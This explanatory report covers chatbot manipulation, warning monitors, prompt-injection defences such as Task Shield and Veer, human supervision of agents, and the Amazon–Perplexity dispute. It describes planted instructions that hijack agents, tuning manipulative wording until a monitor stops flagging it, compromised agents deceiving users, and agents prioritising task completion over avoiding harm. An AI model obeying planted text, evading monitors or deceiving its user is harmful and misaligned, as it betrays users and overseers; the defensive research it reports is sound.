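Several browser tools already detect dark patterns on web pages and point them out. One of them, Dark Pita, also lets users change that part of the page. According to *AI Watchdog*'s review of earlier work, however, the developers of such tools measured what users learned or whether they liked the tool, but seldom whether it changed their choices. A system called SHIELD detects manipulative replies from companion chatbots, but its developers tested it on artificial single-turn conversations.

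The AI Watchdog experiment measured the choices people made after a chatbot tried to manipulate them. In two conversations with GPT-4o, 150 Americans planned a week in Paris and researched a presentation about social media. Each of them received 28 replies, ten of which followed instructions to manipulate, for example by flattering the user, inventing a personal memory or slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised. The user made a choice after each of those ten. In one case, the chatbot warmly described a hotel as "a boutique gem" and described another nearby in one flat sentence, although the second hotel was cheaper and had better Google ratings.

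A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, checked every exchange. For some participants, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when this model flagged possible manipulation. The dog's message named the suspected tactic and included a question about the conversation, but didn't recommend a choice. Some of these participants could dismiss the message, and others had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups had no live warnings but read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote a manipulative message as an exercise. Each group had 30 people. The table gives averages in per cent.

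| Protection | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 3.7 |
| Briefing | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3 | 10.7 |
| Immediate warning, dismissible | 53.7 | 4.3 |
| Immediate warning, reply required | 63.0 | 0.7 |

Only the dismissible warning made a statistically significant difference compared with no protection. Without protection, 15 of 30 people chose the worse hotel, compared with 4 of 30 who saw the dismissible warning.

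Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged none of the ten. The warned participants also reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. The dog seems to have changed their behaviour but not their opinion of the chatbot. The low flagging rate is weak evidence for this, because someone who has just been warned about a message has little reason to report it.

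A gap of six points between groups of 30 could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that an immediate warning works better than a briefing. It also doesn't show that requiring a reply does harm. The researchers had expected the required reply to work best, but they found no benefit.

The model that issued the warnings also raised false alarms fairly often. In the group with dismissible warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations and raised 4.1 alarms about other replies. It therefore gave about 13 warnings in 28 replies, and about a third of them were about replies meant to be harmless. This may have made people suspicious of everything the chatbot wrote. The reported rates cover only the choices the chatbot tried to steer, so they don't show whether the warnings also put people off good advice.

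Following the chatbot's steer wasn't always a mistake. If the chatbot complimented a participant and then made a sensible suggestion, accepting it counted against the participant. The hotel choice is better evidence because one option was worse on both price and rating, although participants didn't have to pay for the hotel or stay there.

In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference. The dog may have done better because it reacted to particular things the chatbot wrote, while the warning described the chatbot in general and the labels described the books. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, however.

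### Making senders post a bond

In 2004, Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed that strangers post a bond, a small deposit, before sending someone an email. The recipient can keep the money if they didn't want the message, and otherwise it goes back to the sender. Friends and colleagues don't need to deposit anything. Filters and warnings have to judge a message by its content, while a bond gives the sender a reason to consider whether anyone wants it.

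Take the mass mailing that earned its sender 0.4 cents per message, with a sending cost (c) of 0.1 cents and a one in 10,000 chance (p) of a $50 sale (R). If the bond is b and a share q of the recipients keep it, then

profit per message = pR − c − qb

If the bond is 10 cents, the mailing loses money once more than 4 per cent of recipients keep it, because the average forfeit then exceeds the profit of 0.4 cents per message. If everyone except the one buyer keeps the bond, the sender of 10,000 messages forfeits about $1,000, and the $40 profit becomes a loss of about $960. To break even, the sender would need a sale from about one message in 500, compared with one in 50,000 without the bond.

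The bond barely affects people who write few messages. A student who sends a question to 20 researchers and annoys two of them loses 20 cents. If a recipient's time is worth $30 an hour, 10 cents pays for 12 seconds, which is enough to recognise and delete a message but not to read it. Most of the benefit would come from the bond deterring people from sending unwanted messages.

A bond deters people who want to make money more than it deters others. If AI Village's agents had sent 500 Christmas letters, the bonds would have cost at most $50, which a research project could easily afford. Recipients could also keep the money for messages they were glad to get, and swindlers could set up thousands of addresses to collect bonds. Someone also has to hold the deposits, and an email provider that demanded bonds on its own would mostly cut its customers off from strangers who use other providers.

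### A new gatekeeper and a new target

A shield decides what its user sees, the same power that made platforms a concern. Lazar and colleagues accept that agents between people and all their digital services could give technology companies even finer control. Lazar, Kapoor and Kolt (2025) warn in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that agents run by platforms could deepen surveillance and lock-in.

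Lazar and colleagues reply that people already have a gatekeeper, which they can't inspect. If a shield keeps its user's preferences in plain words, the user can ask why it hid something and correct it. That is an advantage, but it depends on the shield's answers being accurate, and Lazar and colleagues admit that a model's account of its own reasoning isn't perfectly faithful.

A warning system has a similar problem. *AI Watchdog* describes its monitor as a second layer of persuasion on top of the first. A hotel chain that owned the monitor could make it warn users only about praise for other hotels, and the experiment suggests that people might change their choice without feeling manipulated. The paper therefore calls for independent audits of the monitor as well as the chatbot.

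They also want it to run on the user's own device. Their prototype ran on a research server, but they chose an openly available model so later versions could run locally. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more also went along with the steering more often and noticed less manipulation. These correlations were weak to moderate, but a company that read everyone's conversations could use such signs to find the customers who are easiest to persuade. Freiberger finds it ironic that the privacy guardian must also know a lot about its user's habits to protect them, and warns that companies could capture it.

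A shield also has to read whatever it protects its user from, so attackers can target the shield itself. Giving it few powers limits the damage an attack can do. At worst, the dog could stay silent or bark at the wrong moment, because it couldn't change the chatbot's reply or book a hotel.

### Warnings take attention too

If each notification from the intention assistant takes ten seconds, about 65 of them would use up the 11 minutes a day that it saved. The review in *AI Watchdog* cites research showing that people get used to repeated warnings and stop heeding them, and that they are more likely to disregard warnings that arrive in the middle of a task. This is a problem for immediate warnings, which are designed to interrupt. In the experiment, they had to work for only 30 to 40 minutes, so it's unclear whether people would still heed them after a month.

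Freiberger proposes that the shield handle routine cases by itself. It would accept or reject cookies according to the user's profile, record its reasons for the user to check, and ask only if a privacy policy was unclear or the risk was high. The rule for notifications follows the same logic. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, and an agent that seldom asks will make some mistakes that its user never hears about.

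Setting up a shield also takes effort. Some participants in the intention study grew tired of answering questions at the start of every session. Lazar and colleagues accept that many people prefer a feed that requires nothing of them, and write that there is "no easy solution" to this.

### What a filter hides

Suppose a feed contains 200 posts, of which the user would want to see 20, and a filter sorts 90 per cent of both kinds correctly. The user sees 18 wanted posts and 18 unwanted ones, which is a great improvement on scrolling through 200. But the filter has also hidden two wanted posts, and the user cannot tell that they are missing. Karl Deutsch raised this worry about Herbert Simon's plans for throwing information away.

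A filter can delay or alter content instead of removing it. A digest holds messages for later, and DIY-MOD changes a post but leaves it in the feed. For posts that are hidden, a weekly list of 20 chosen at random would let users check for mistakes with little effort.

Critics also fear that personal agents would put people in filter bubbles. Lazar and colleagues find this exaggerated, because people can already choose a narrow range of opinions and most don't, and a user can ask an agent for variety in plain words. They take the loss of shared experience more seriously. People form their tastes partly by seeing what others like, and they would see less of this on a network visited mainly by agents. Lazar and colleagues reply that designers can decide which activities to leave to people.

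A very good filter can make its user careless. *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers* (2022) models people for whom checking takes effort, and cites evidence that they take content at face value when the filter is excellent. For example, if 100 fraudulent messages reach someone who checks carefully and falls for 5 per cent of them, 5 succeed. If a filter removes 90 of those messages, but the user stops checking and falls for half of the remaining 10, 5 still succeed, so the user has saved a lot of effort but is no safer.

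### How the other side can adapt

In the AI Watchdog experiment, the chatbot followed fixed instructions and made no attempt to evade the monitor. A company could test its wording against the same openly available model until the monitor stopped flagging it. Having to hide makes a persuader less effective, as it did in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, but the models there still steered many people. A shield that only makes persuaders hide their manipulation would therefore remove just part of its effect.

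Platforms can also block shields. Lazar expects the major ones to stop agents from browsing on a user's behalf, and sees better prospects for shields on open networks such as Mastodon. Lazar thinks Apple is likely to build a guardian, since it could act independently of the big social networks. Lazar and colleagues hope regulators will protect competition, and think the spread of AI agents in general may make the platforms' resistance futile.

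Keeping up with opponents who adapt also costs money. *Push and Pull* (2024) argues that tools for sorting and filtering content are undersupplied, like other public goods, because they benefit many people but earn their makers too little. A platform can pay its engineers out of the advertising revenue it stands to lose, while a free browser extension may depend on a few volunteers.

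## How can agents be protected against capture?

An AI agent used as a shield can fall for the same tricks as any other agent. Developers can limit where the agent goes, check what it is about to do, check what it has read, or make it ask its user before acting.

### Limiting sites and tools

A web page can't cause an agent to send money if the agent has no way to pay. Google restricts Chrome's agent to sites that are relevant to the task. On some, such as product listings, the agent can read but not act, according to TechBriefly's *google uses gemini critic model to monitor chrome agents* (2025).

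*The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of similar limits on tools in AgentDojo, a set of simulated travel, office, banking and messaging tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. Under the strongest attack, a note marked "important" that told the agent to do something else first, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's instruction in 47.7 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 6.8 per cent when GPT-4o had only the tools that the user's task required.

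These limits don't help when the attack needs the same tool as the task. If a user asks an agent to email Alice a summary of a website, and the page tells the agent to send Alice a suspicious link, the agent needs email for both. The limits also don't stop most dark patterns, because these appear on the site the agent needs for the task. For example, a site where the user wants to buy flowers may pre-select premium shipping.

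### Checking each action against the user's goal

Jia and colleagues built Task Shield, which checks whether an instruction serves the user's request rather than whether it looks harmful. A language model first lists the user's instructions, t₁, t₂ and so on. It then extracts every instruction e from the agent's plans and from the text that tools return, and scores how much e contributes to each of the user's instructions, from 0 to 1. Task Shield adds up the scores:

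S(e) = s(e, t₁) + s(e, t₂) + …

If an instruction's total score is zero, the defence flags it, blocks any tool call based on it and reminds the agent what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks how many appointments they have on 15 May. A request to open the calendar scores 0.9 and goes ahead. If a calendar entry contains an instruction to email text to a stranger, that instruction scores 0.

With Task Shield, the attack succeeded in 2.1 per cent of cases. GPT-4o completed 69.8 per cent of the users' tasks while under attack, compared with 50.1 per cent without a defence and 56.3 per cent with limited tools. Task Shield requires additional model calls for every reply and every tool result. Jia and colleagues tested it only on GPT models, which newer models have since replaced.

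Task Shield has difficulty when users want an agent to follow instructions it finds. If a user says "complete my to-do list", Task Shield has to accept whatever is on the list, so anyone who can add an item may be able to direct the agent. The zero threshold also lets through anything slightly relevant. An offer of insurance for the trip the user is booking could easily score above zero.

According to Google Cloud, Chrome also has a checker that can veto a proposed action and sees only a description of it, not the page. This limited view protects the checker from planted text, but may also cause it to miss a change to the shopping basket. After repeated failures, Chrome hands control back to the user, 9to5Google reports.

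### When the right action has the wrong result

A shopping agent that presses "checkout" is doing what the user asked and following no planted instruction, even if the shop has added an unrequested warranty to the basket. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) describes a defence called Veer for such cases. Veer predicts what an action would do given the page's current settings. If the result would include something the user didn't ask for, Veer corrects the page, for instance by declining the warranty. It then verifies the correction and lets the agent continue.

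Veer was tested on TrickyArena, the test sites built by Ersoy and colleagues, with an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna. The table gives results in per cent for 88 cases, each with one dark pattern. The last column shows the share of tasks that the agent finished without falling for the pattern.

| Defence | Fell for the pattern | Finished the task | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 80.7 | 60.2 |
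| Marking web text as untrusted | 26.1 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 17.0 | 80.7 | 69.3 |
| Guard model | 27.3 | 80.7 | 62.5 |
| Veer, blocking only | 11.4 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| Veer | 4.5 | 86.4 | 85.2 |

Marking web text as untrusted, a defence against prompt injection, did not help against dark patterns. On sites with several of them, the agent fell for at least one in 58.8 per cent of cases with this defence and 54.4 per cent without it. Blocking harmful actions made the agent safer but often left it unable to get past the checkout.

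Veer can correct only the problems it can see, so it can't correct a charge that exists only on the shop's server. A vague request also makes it hard to tell which extras the user would want. Every defence failed against one pattern on the news site. The researchers adapted the rival defences themselves, so an independent comparison might show a smaller gap between them and Veer.

Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, trained a model to judge each click before the agent makes it. Training penalised approving a deceptive click up to ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one. They report a 53.8 per cent reduction in susceptibility, but one of their three agents had clicked something deceptive in only 2 per cent of tasks before the defence was added. Much of the benefit came from correcting ordinary misclicks. When Yang and colleagues tested the part of this defence that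 they could reproduce, their agent fell for 34.1 per cent of deceptive patterns, slightly more than with no defence.

### Verifying claims before acting on them

Suppose a website sells airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90 per cent of the price after three days. If the promise is false, an agent looking for a cheap flight may lose its user's money, even though the page contains no malicious instruction to detect. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that agents need to check such claims as a human fact-checker would. The agent would pick the claims worth checking, look for evidence elsewhere, investigate the source, decide what to believe and explain the decision to the user.

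To test the idea, Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios with the help of an AI model, covering charity, finance, health, law, politics and useless products. In each scenario, a model doing research for a user found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary. The 19 models each included between 61.7 and 98.3 per cent of the documents, and they included those about fake charities almost every time.

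Schlichtkrull then gave the models a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. The average inclusion rate fell from 89 per cent to 39 per cent with the refutation, 15 per cent with the note and 5 per cent with both. Larger models were not consistently better at using this information.

The models in these tests were given good fact-checks, but a real agent would have to produce its own. Current systems judge only 60 to 65 per cent of real claims correctly, according to Schlichtkrull. GPT-4.1 relayed 90 per cent of the documents without help and 45 per cent when given a refutation. If a system found the refutation in 60 per cent of cases and nothing in the rest, GPT-4.1 would relay 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 90 = 63 per cent. The test also contained only attacks, so a model that rejected every document would have scored perfectly.

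Fact-checking is most useful against outright lies. It doesn't help against a pre-ticked box, and it may miss a page that misleads with true facts. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) tests agents on pairs of pages that differ only in whether a chart is misleading. A chart with a cut-off axis can make a small price difference look large even though every number on it is correct.

Some deception targets only machines. When resellers were asking up to $9,000 for a scarce graphics card, people posted fake eBay listings that warned human buyers away but could still trick bots. Schlichtkrull calls this "botbait" and suspects that people have fewer scruples about cheating a machine.

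### Agents, people, and people supervising agents

If software can't determine whether an action is safe, the agent can ask its user. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps on 16 websites they built, each with one task and one dark pattern. They left out attention-capture patterns because they could not define a clear harm to measure.

Six agents attempted every task. Four used the Browser Use software with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two were commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator. All six resisted urgency, scarcity, popularity claims and shaming, but rarely because they recognised a trick. GPT-4o, for example, said it chose one item because it was the first at a reasonable price.

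Noticing a pattern often didn't help either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both saw a ticked box that consented to data sharing and left it alone. One of them reasoned that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noticed a duplicate item in the basket but still went on to the checkout. Tang and colleagues conclude that the agents prioritized finishing the task and skipped corrections that required an extra step. They suggest that training rewards completion and that recordings of human clicks don't show why someone hesitated. However, the agents' written reasons may not reflect what drove their choices.

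Operator did best, avoiding 11 patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five. The second part of the study therefore used Operator, with 22 people who didn't know the study was about dark patterns. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching a recording. They could pause the recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip the task if they disagreed.

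The table shows how often people avoided each pattern, in per cent. It omits the four patterns that everyone avoided both ways: adding steps, choice overload, urgency and shaming.

| Dark pattern | Operator alone | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked consent | Asked | 33 | 80 |
| Trick wording | Asked | 45 | 82 |
| Forced data sharing | Asked | 25 | 50 |
| Clause hidden in the terms | Asked | 20 | 33 |
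| Forced registration | Asked | 40 | 25 |
| Item added to the basket | Avoided | 70 | 100 |
| Disguised ad | Avoided | 70 | 92 |
| Repeated pop-up | Avoided | 83 | 100 |
| Emotional wording | Avoided | 83 | 100 |
| Prominent premium plan | Avoided | 91 | 100 |
| Scarcity claim | Avoided | 91 | 100 |
| Popularity claim | Avoided | 100 | 91 |

On average across the 16 patterns, people avoided the pattern 72 per cent of the time when working alone and 85 per cent of the time when supervising an agent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but four of those were ties, so it helped in ten and hurt in two. Each cell had only about 11 people, so the smaller differences could be chance.

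Some of the improvement probably came from Operator, which had avoided seven of the listed patterns by itself. The five it had asked about are a better test of human judgment. Supervisors avoided those five 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for people working alone.

Not all of these failures were mistakes. The only way to avoid forced registration, forced data sharing or the hidden clause was to abandon the task, and someone who knowingly accepted the terms still counted as having fallen for the pattern. Others failed because they habitually skimmed the page or took registration for granted.

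### What supervisors stop seeing

Participants supervising an agent often avoided a dark pattern by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, without identifying the pattern. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66 per cent of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59 per cent of those they did alone.

Tang and colleagues call one cause attentional tunnelling, meaning that supervisors looked at the product the agent had picked and ignored the rest of the page. One participant said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then looked at the site again and realised the bags might be too small.

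The screen also took a lot of attention to follow. It showed the agent's plan beside its actions, and eight participants described switching back and forth between the two and missing things. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms, but wanted to decide on purchases themselves. Some were frustrated when it chose between several reasonable products without asking.

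*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 agent systems and describes the "watch mode" in two commercial agents, Operator and ChatGPT agent. On sensitive sites, such as a bank or an email account, the agent requires the user to watch and stops taking its regular screenshots. If watch mode starts too rarely, the agent may act unsupervised on a sensitive page, but if it starts too often, it keeps interrupting the user. Feng and colleagues compare watch mode to Tesla's driver assistance, where drivers must keep their hands on the wheel but can still stop paying attention.

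### Each question costs attention

An agent that needs constant supervision saves its user little time. If it saves 20 minutes on a booking but each confirmation takes 30 seconds to read carefully, 40 confirmations use up the 20 minutes.

People pay less attention to approval requests when they get many of them, as they do with repeated warnings. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats human attention as a budget. It imagines one system that asks for five approvals a day and another that asks for 500. The first reviewer can read every request, while the second is tired by the three-hundredth and approves a malicious action without noticing.

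There is evidence that users give up on approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. Because all the reports involve damage, they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising in a different way rather than supervising less.

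The earlier rule for notifications can be adapted to confirmations. Let p be the chance that an action is a mistake, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that the user would catch it and k the cost of asking. The agent should ask only if

pLd > k

Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of costing the user $100, and answering the agent's question about it takes 30 seconds, worth 25 cents at $30 an hour. If the user would catch half of such mistakes, asking saves 50 cents on average, so the agent should ask. If the user is tired and would catch only a fifth, asking saves 20 cents, which is less than the user's time is worth. Every unnecessary question makes later ones less useful because it lowers d, the share of mistakes the user would catch.

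An agent could learn from past approvals when to stop asking, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or have a deadline. The agent would then wrongly conclude that its user doesn't mind, when the user had stopped reading the requests.

Better approval requests would raise d. Tang and colleagues propose that each request show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which suspicious elements it found. One participant wanted to see the top three products before deciding. A shopping agent could show all of this in a single request before payment, along with the total price and every extra in the basket.

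The user would still need a way to verify the agent's summary. A hijacked agent could describe a harmful purchase as harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which people rarely noticed when a compromised agent deceived them. Showing the shop's actual basket beside the summary would at least let the user see the warranty before paying for it.

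## Whom does the agent serve, and can law keep it loyal?

Guard models and approval requests protect a user only if whoever controls the agent wants them to. A platform agent is one that a platform company controls and runs to serve its own business, while an agent advocate answers only to its user. Shops and websites have begun to refuse outside agents, whoever runs them. Lawmakers wrote most rules against deception with human customers in mind.

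### Platform agents and agent advocates

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Lazar and colleagues compare a lawyer, who represents one client, with a matchmaker, who goes between two parties and may care more about the fee than about either of them. Today's platforms resemble the matchmaker, but they also decide what the two parties can do. eBay, for example, detects and forbids attempts to swap contact details.

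People can still get around a platform. A guest who liked an Airbnb flat can book the next stay directly with the owner, and a shopper can read reviews elsewhere. Both take effort, and people stop making that effort once an agent books and shops for them. A platform that controls the agent could then favour its own products, or those of sellers who buy ads or share revenue, and users would have fewer chances to notice.

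Lazar and colleagues expect platform agents to come first for practical reasons. Platform companies already have users and records of how those users work, which help train agents. They have spent billions on AI models and want a return. They can buy or undercut smaller rivals, and many people will find it convenient to use an agent from a company they know. Newer companies such as OpenAI may not be an exception, since they could become platforms themselves. An agent that has learned about its user for years is also harder to leave than a website.

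A platform agent could control both what people see and how they see it. Someone who reads news in several apps still sees some variety, but an agent that browses for them could choose every item, slant its summaries, and express approval or disapproval of their tastes. Targeted ads rely on statistical patterns across huge numbers of people, most of whom never click, whereas an agent would have the kind of detailed knowledge of its user that a close friend has. The paper is forecasting what companies could do and does not test the forecast with an experiment.

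The proposed remedies would give users a real alternative. Governments would support capable open models and affordable computing power, so that an agent acting for a user doesn't depend on a company whose profits it threatens. Open standards would let agents from different makers communicate and show who is responsible for them. Clearinghouses would monitor agents' transactions for fraud and collusion. Competition regulators would stop platforms from blocking agents, and might require platforms to offer an API, an interface that software can use directly.

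Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that a start-up selling agent advocates would have a profit motive too, and could change sides once it had enough users. Nobody can yet guarantee that a model is loyal, even if its maker wants it to be, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They reply that agents can be more or less loyal, and that even a partial move towards agent advocates would help.

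### Why a shop that sells attention might block agents

A shop that sells its visitors' attention has less of it to sell when an agent visits in their place. Amazon earns money from sponsored listings as well as from sales, and both The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent could define how AI is* and EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* describe agents as a threat to its advertising income.

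A simple calculation shows when blocking pays. Suppose a shop earns m on each order, plus a from the ads that a human shopper sees on the way. If the shop admits agents, it earns only m on each of their orders. If it blocks them, a share x of those orders goes elsewhere and people place the rest themselves, so the shop earns (1 − x)(m + a) on average. Blocking is more profitable if

x < a/(m + a)

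If m is $4 and a is $2, the shop should block agents unless it would lose more than a third of the orders. A dominant shop probably loses few customers this way. A smaller shop would lose more, and can also pick up customers that the dominant one turns away. A shop without ads doesn't have this reason to block agents.

The formula assumes that agents bring in no ad income, but they may in the future. In the mock shop built by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, a good position helped a product even when the agent saw that the product was sponsored, so shops could also sell positions to advertisers who want to reach agents.

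An agent's maker could also pay shops for access. In the example, $2 per order would fully compensate the shop. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to work with outside agents eventually, but wants the right "value exchange", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). A company that paid shops for access would have to earn the money back, and an obvious way would be to take commissions from sellers.

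### The shops' own reasons

Shops can also object to agents for reasons unrelated to ads. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer sent a letter to Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has a built-in agent. In the letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) wrote that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection and phishing. Perplexity's terms also let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Kaba argued that Amazon couldn't manage these risks while the agent posed as an ordinary Chrome browser.

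Kaba added that customers got worse service. Comet might not pick the best price or delivery method, and it didn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery.

The security argument is serious because an agent logged in to someone's account can spend their money, and researchers have often hijacked agents with planted text. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block agents from customers' accounts for security reasons, according to a report by The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Glossy's *As AI shopping agents proliferate, both retailers and consumers have concerns* lists fraud and unreliability among retailers' worries.

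Some evidence supports the complaint about service too. In a November 2026 Visa study described by CNBC, 22 models attempted tasks such as buying a TV, a laptop or a hair appliance. They failed in about 43 per cent of runs, and in more than half of those the agent bought something that didn't meet the customer's requirements. More than a fifth of all runs therefore ended in a wrong purchase, which in practice might mean a return or a complaint for the shop.

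Kaba said Amazon's shop helps customers find products through reviews, prices, delivery speed and their own shopping history, but didn't mention ads. By March 2026, Amazon was also citing harm to its advertising business, according to Glossy. A shop that cared only about security could admit agents that identify themselves and pass a test. It isn't clear whether Amazon would admit such agents, because it says the ones it has blocked hid what they were.

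### Amazon against Perplexity

According to Kaba, the dispute began in November 2024, when Perplexity placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent in its store and blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. In a letter dated October 31, Amazon gave Perplexity until the following Monday to identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them.

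Perplexity called this "bullying", and Amazon sued within days, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that penalises people for accessing a computer without permission. Amazon's customers have permission to use its shop, but Amazon had refused to give Perplexity permission. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit appeals court had ruled against a company that kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to the company's service. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that precedent when she ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's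 systems while the case continued and to destroy the data they had collected.

The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal. Civil liberties groups and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges thought the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

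The judges ruled only on computer access under this statute and a similar California one, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners were best placed to protect themselves and the public from "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). On September 10, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

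Amazon then turned to contract law. On September 21, it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, it had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. In a pop-up, Amazon told Muse users that the agent's access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The lawsuit against Perplexity was still open in early December.

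The appeals court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. This shifts some of the legal risk from Perplexity to its customers. In comments added to McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue those customers. He thinks that websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors but will claim too much of it, and that people can't research the terms of every site before they visit.

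Perplexity's success against Amazon doesn't make Comet an agent advocate. On November 30, Perplexity faced a class action over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works, according to *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026). The claim is still only an allegation, but it concerns what Perplexity can learn about Comet's users, which access to Amazon wouldn't change.

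### Which companies let agents in?

The table combines the October report by The Verge and the November report by CNBC.

| Policy | Companies |
|---|---|
| Admit at least some shopping agents | Walmart, Best Buy, Sephora, Shopify's network of shops |
| Let agents browse but not pay | Coach, Gap |
| Admits agents whose makers pay for its data | Yelp |
| Block or restrict agents | Amazon, eBay, Kohl's, United Airlines, Delta, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab |

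The Verge lists Gap among the retailers that let Muse shop on their sites, while CNBC reports that Gap doesn't let agents check out. Both could be right if Gap has made an exception for its partner. Such deals favour large agent companies, because a small maker of agent advocates would struggle to negotiate with hundreds of shops. Shops can also block agents by accident, as an August audit found Target sometimes did.

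Amazon's own shopping agent, Buy for Me, buys from other retailers' websites for Amazon customers. The Information reports that some retailers suspected Amazon of using bots to collect their listings and complained that product information was out of date. Amazon says retailers can opt out at any time. So Amazon accepts that a shop may refuse an agent, but it expects other agent companies to get the shop's agreement first.

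The market is still small. According to Bain & Co. research cited by CNBC, agents make 0.4 per cent of online purchases worldwide and account for 0.2 per cent of their value. The average agent order is therefore worth about half the average online order.

In *Agents vs ecommerce*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues that the blocks were inevitable because sellers profit from making prices hard to compare. They add fees late in the checkout and use surveillance to charge different customers different prices. An agent that compares the full cost of every offer would threaten that income, so a plan that depends on sellers welcoming such agents requires them to act against their own interests. Doctorow concedes that shops also have legitimate complaints. For example, an agent can keep renewing a temporary hold on a second-hand item so that nobody else can buy it.

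This explains a shop with hidden fees better than it explains Walmart or Shopify, which have invited agents in. Doctorow also attributes all the growth in profitability at the largest companies to such tactics, a much bigger claim than he needs for his argument.

Sellers with hidden fees may not want to block agents, because they can profit from visits by agents that overlook those fees. In SusBench, agents rarely opened the details of an extra fee. Doctorow's argument will apply more strongly if agents learn to find every charge.

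### If a seller deceives the agent, has it deceived the user?

Suppose an airline's checkout page has travel insurance ticked in advance, and a traveller's agent leaves it ticked without the traveller seeing the page. In the European Union, the traveller has a good claim to a refund. Under Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader needs express consent for extra payments and must refund any it obtained through a default option instead. The rule depends on what the trader did, so it shouldn't matter whether a person or an agent overlooked the box.

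Article 25 of the Digital Services Act covers more kinds of deceptive design but fewer websites. Since February 2024, it has prohibited all but the smallest online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies to marketplaces and social networks, but not to an airline that sells its own tickets. It also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because it judged the site's blue checkmarks deceptive.

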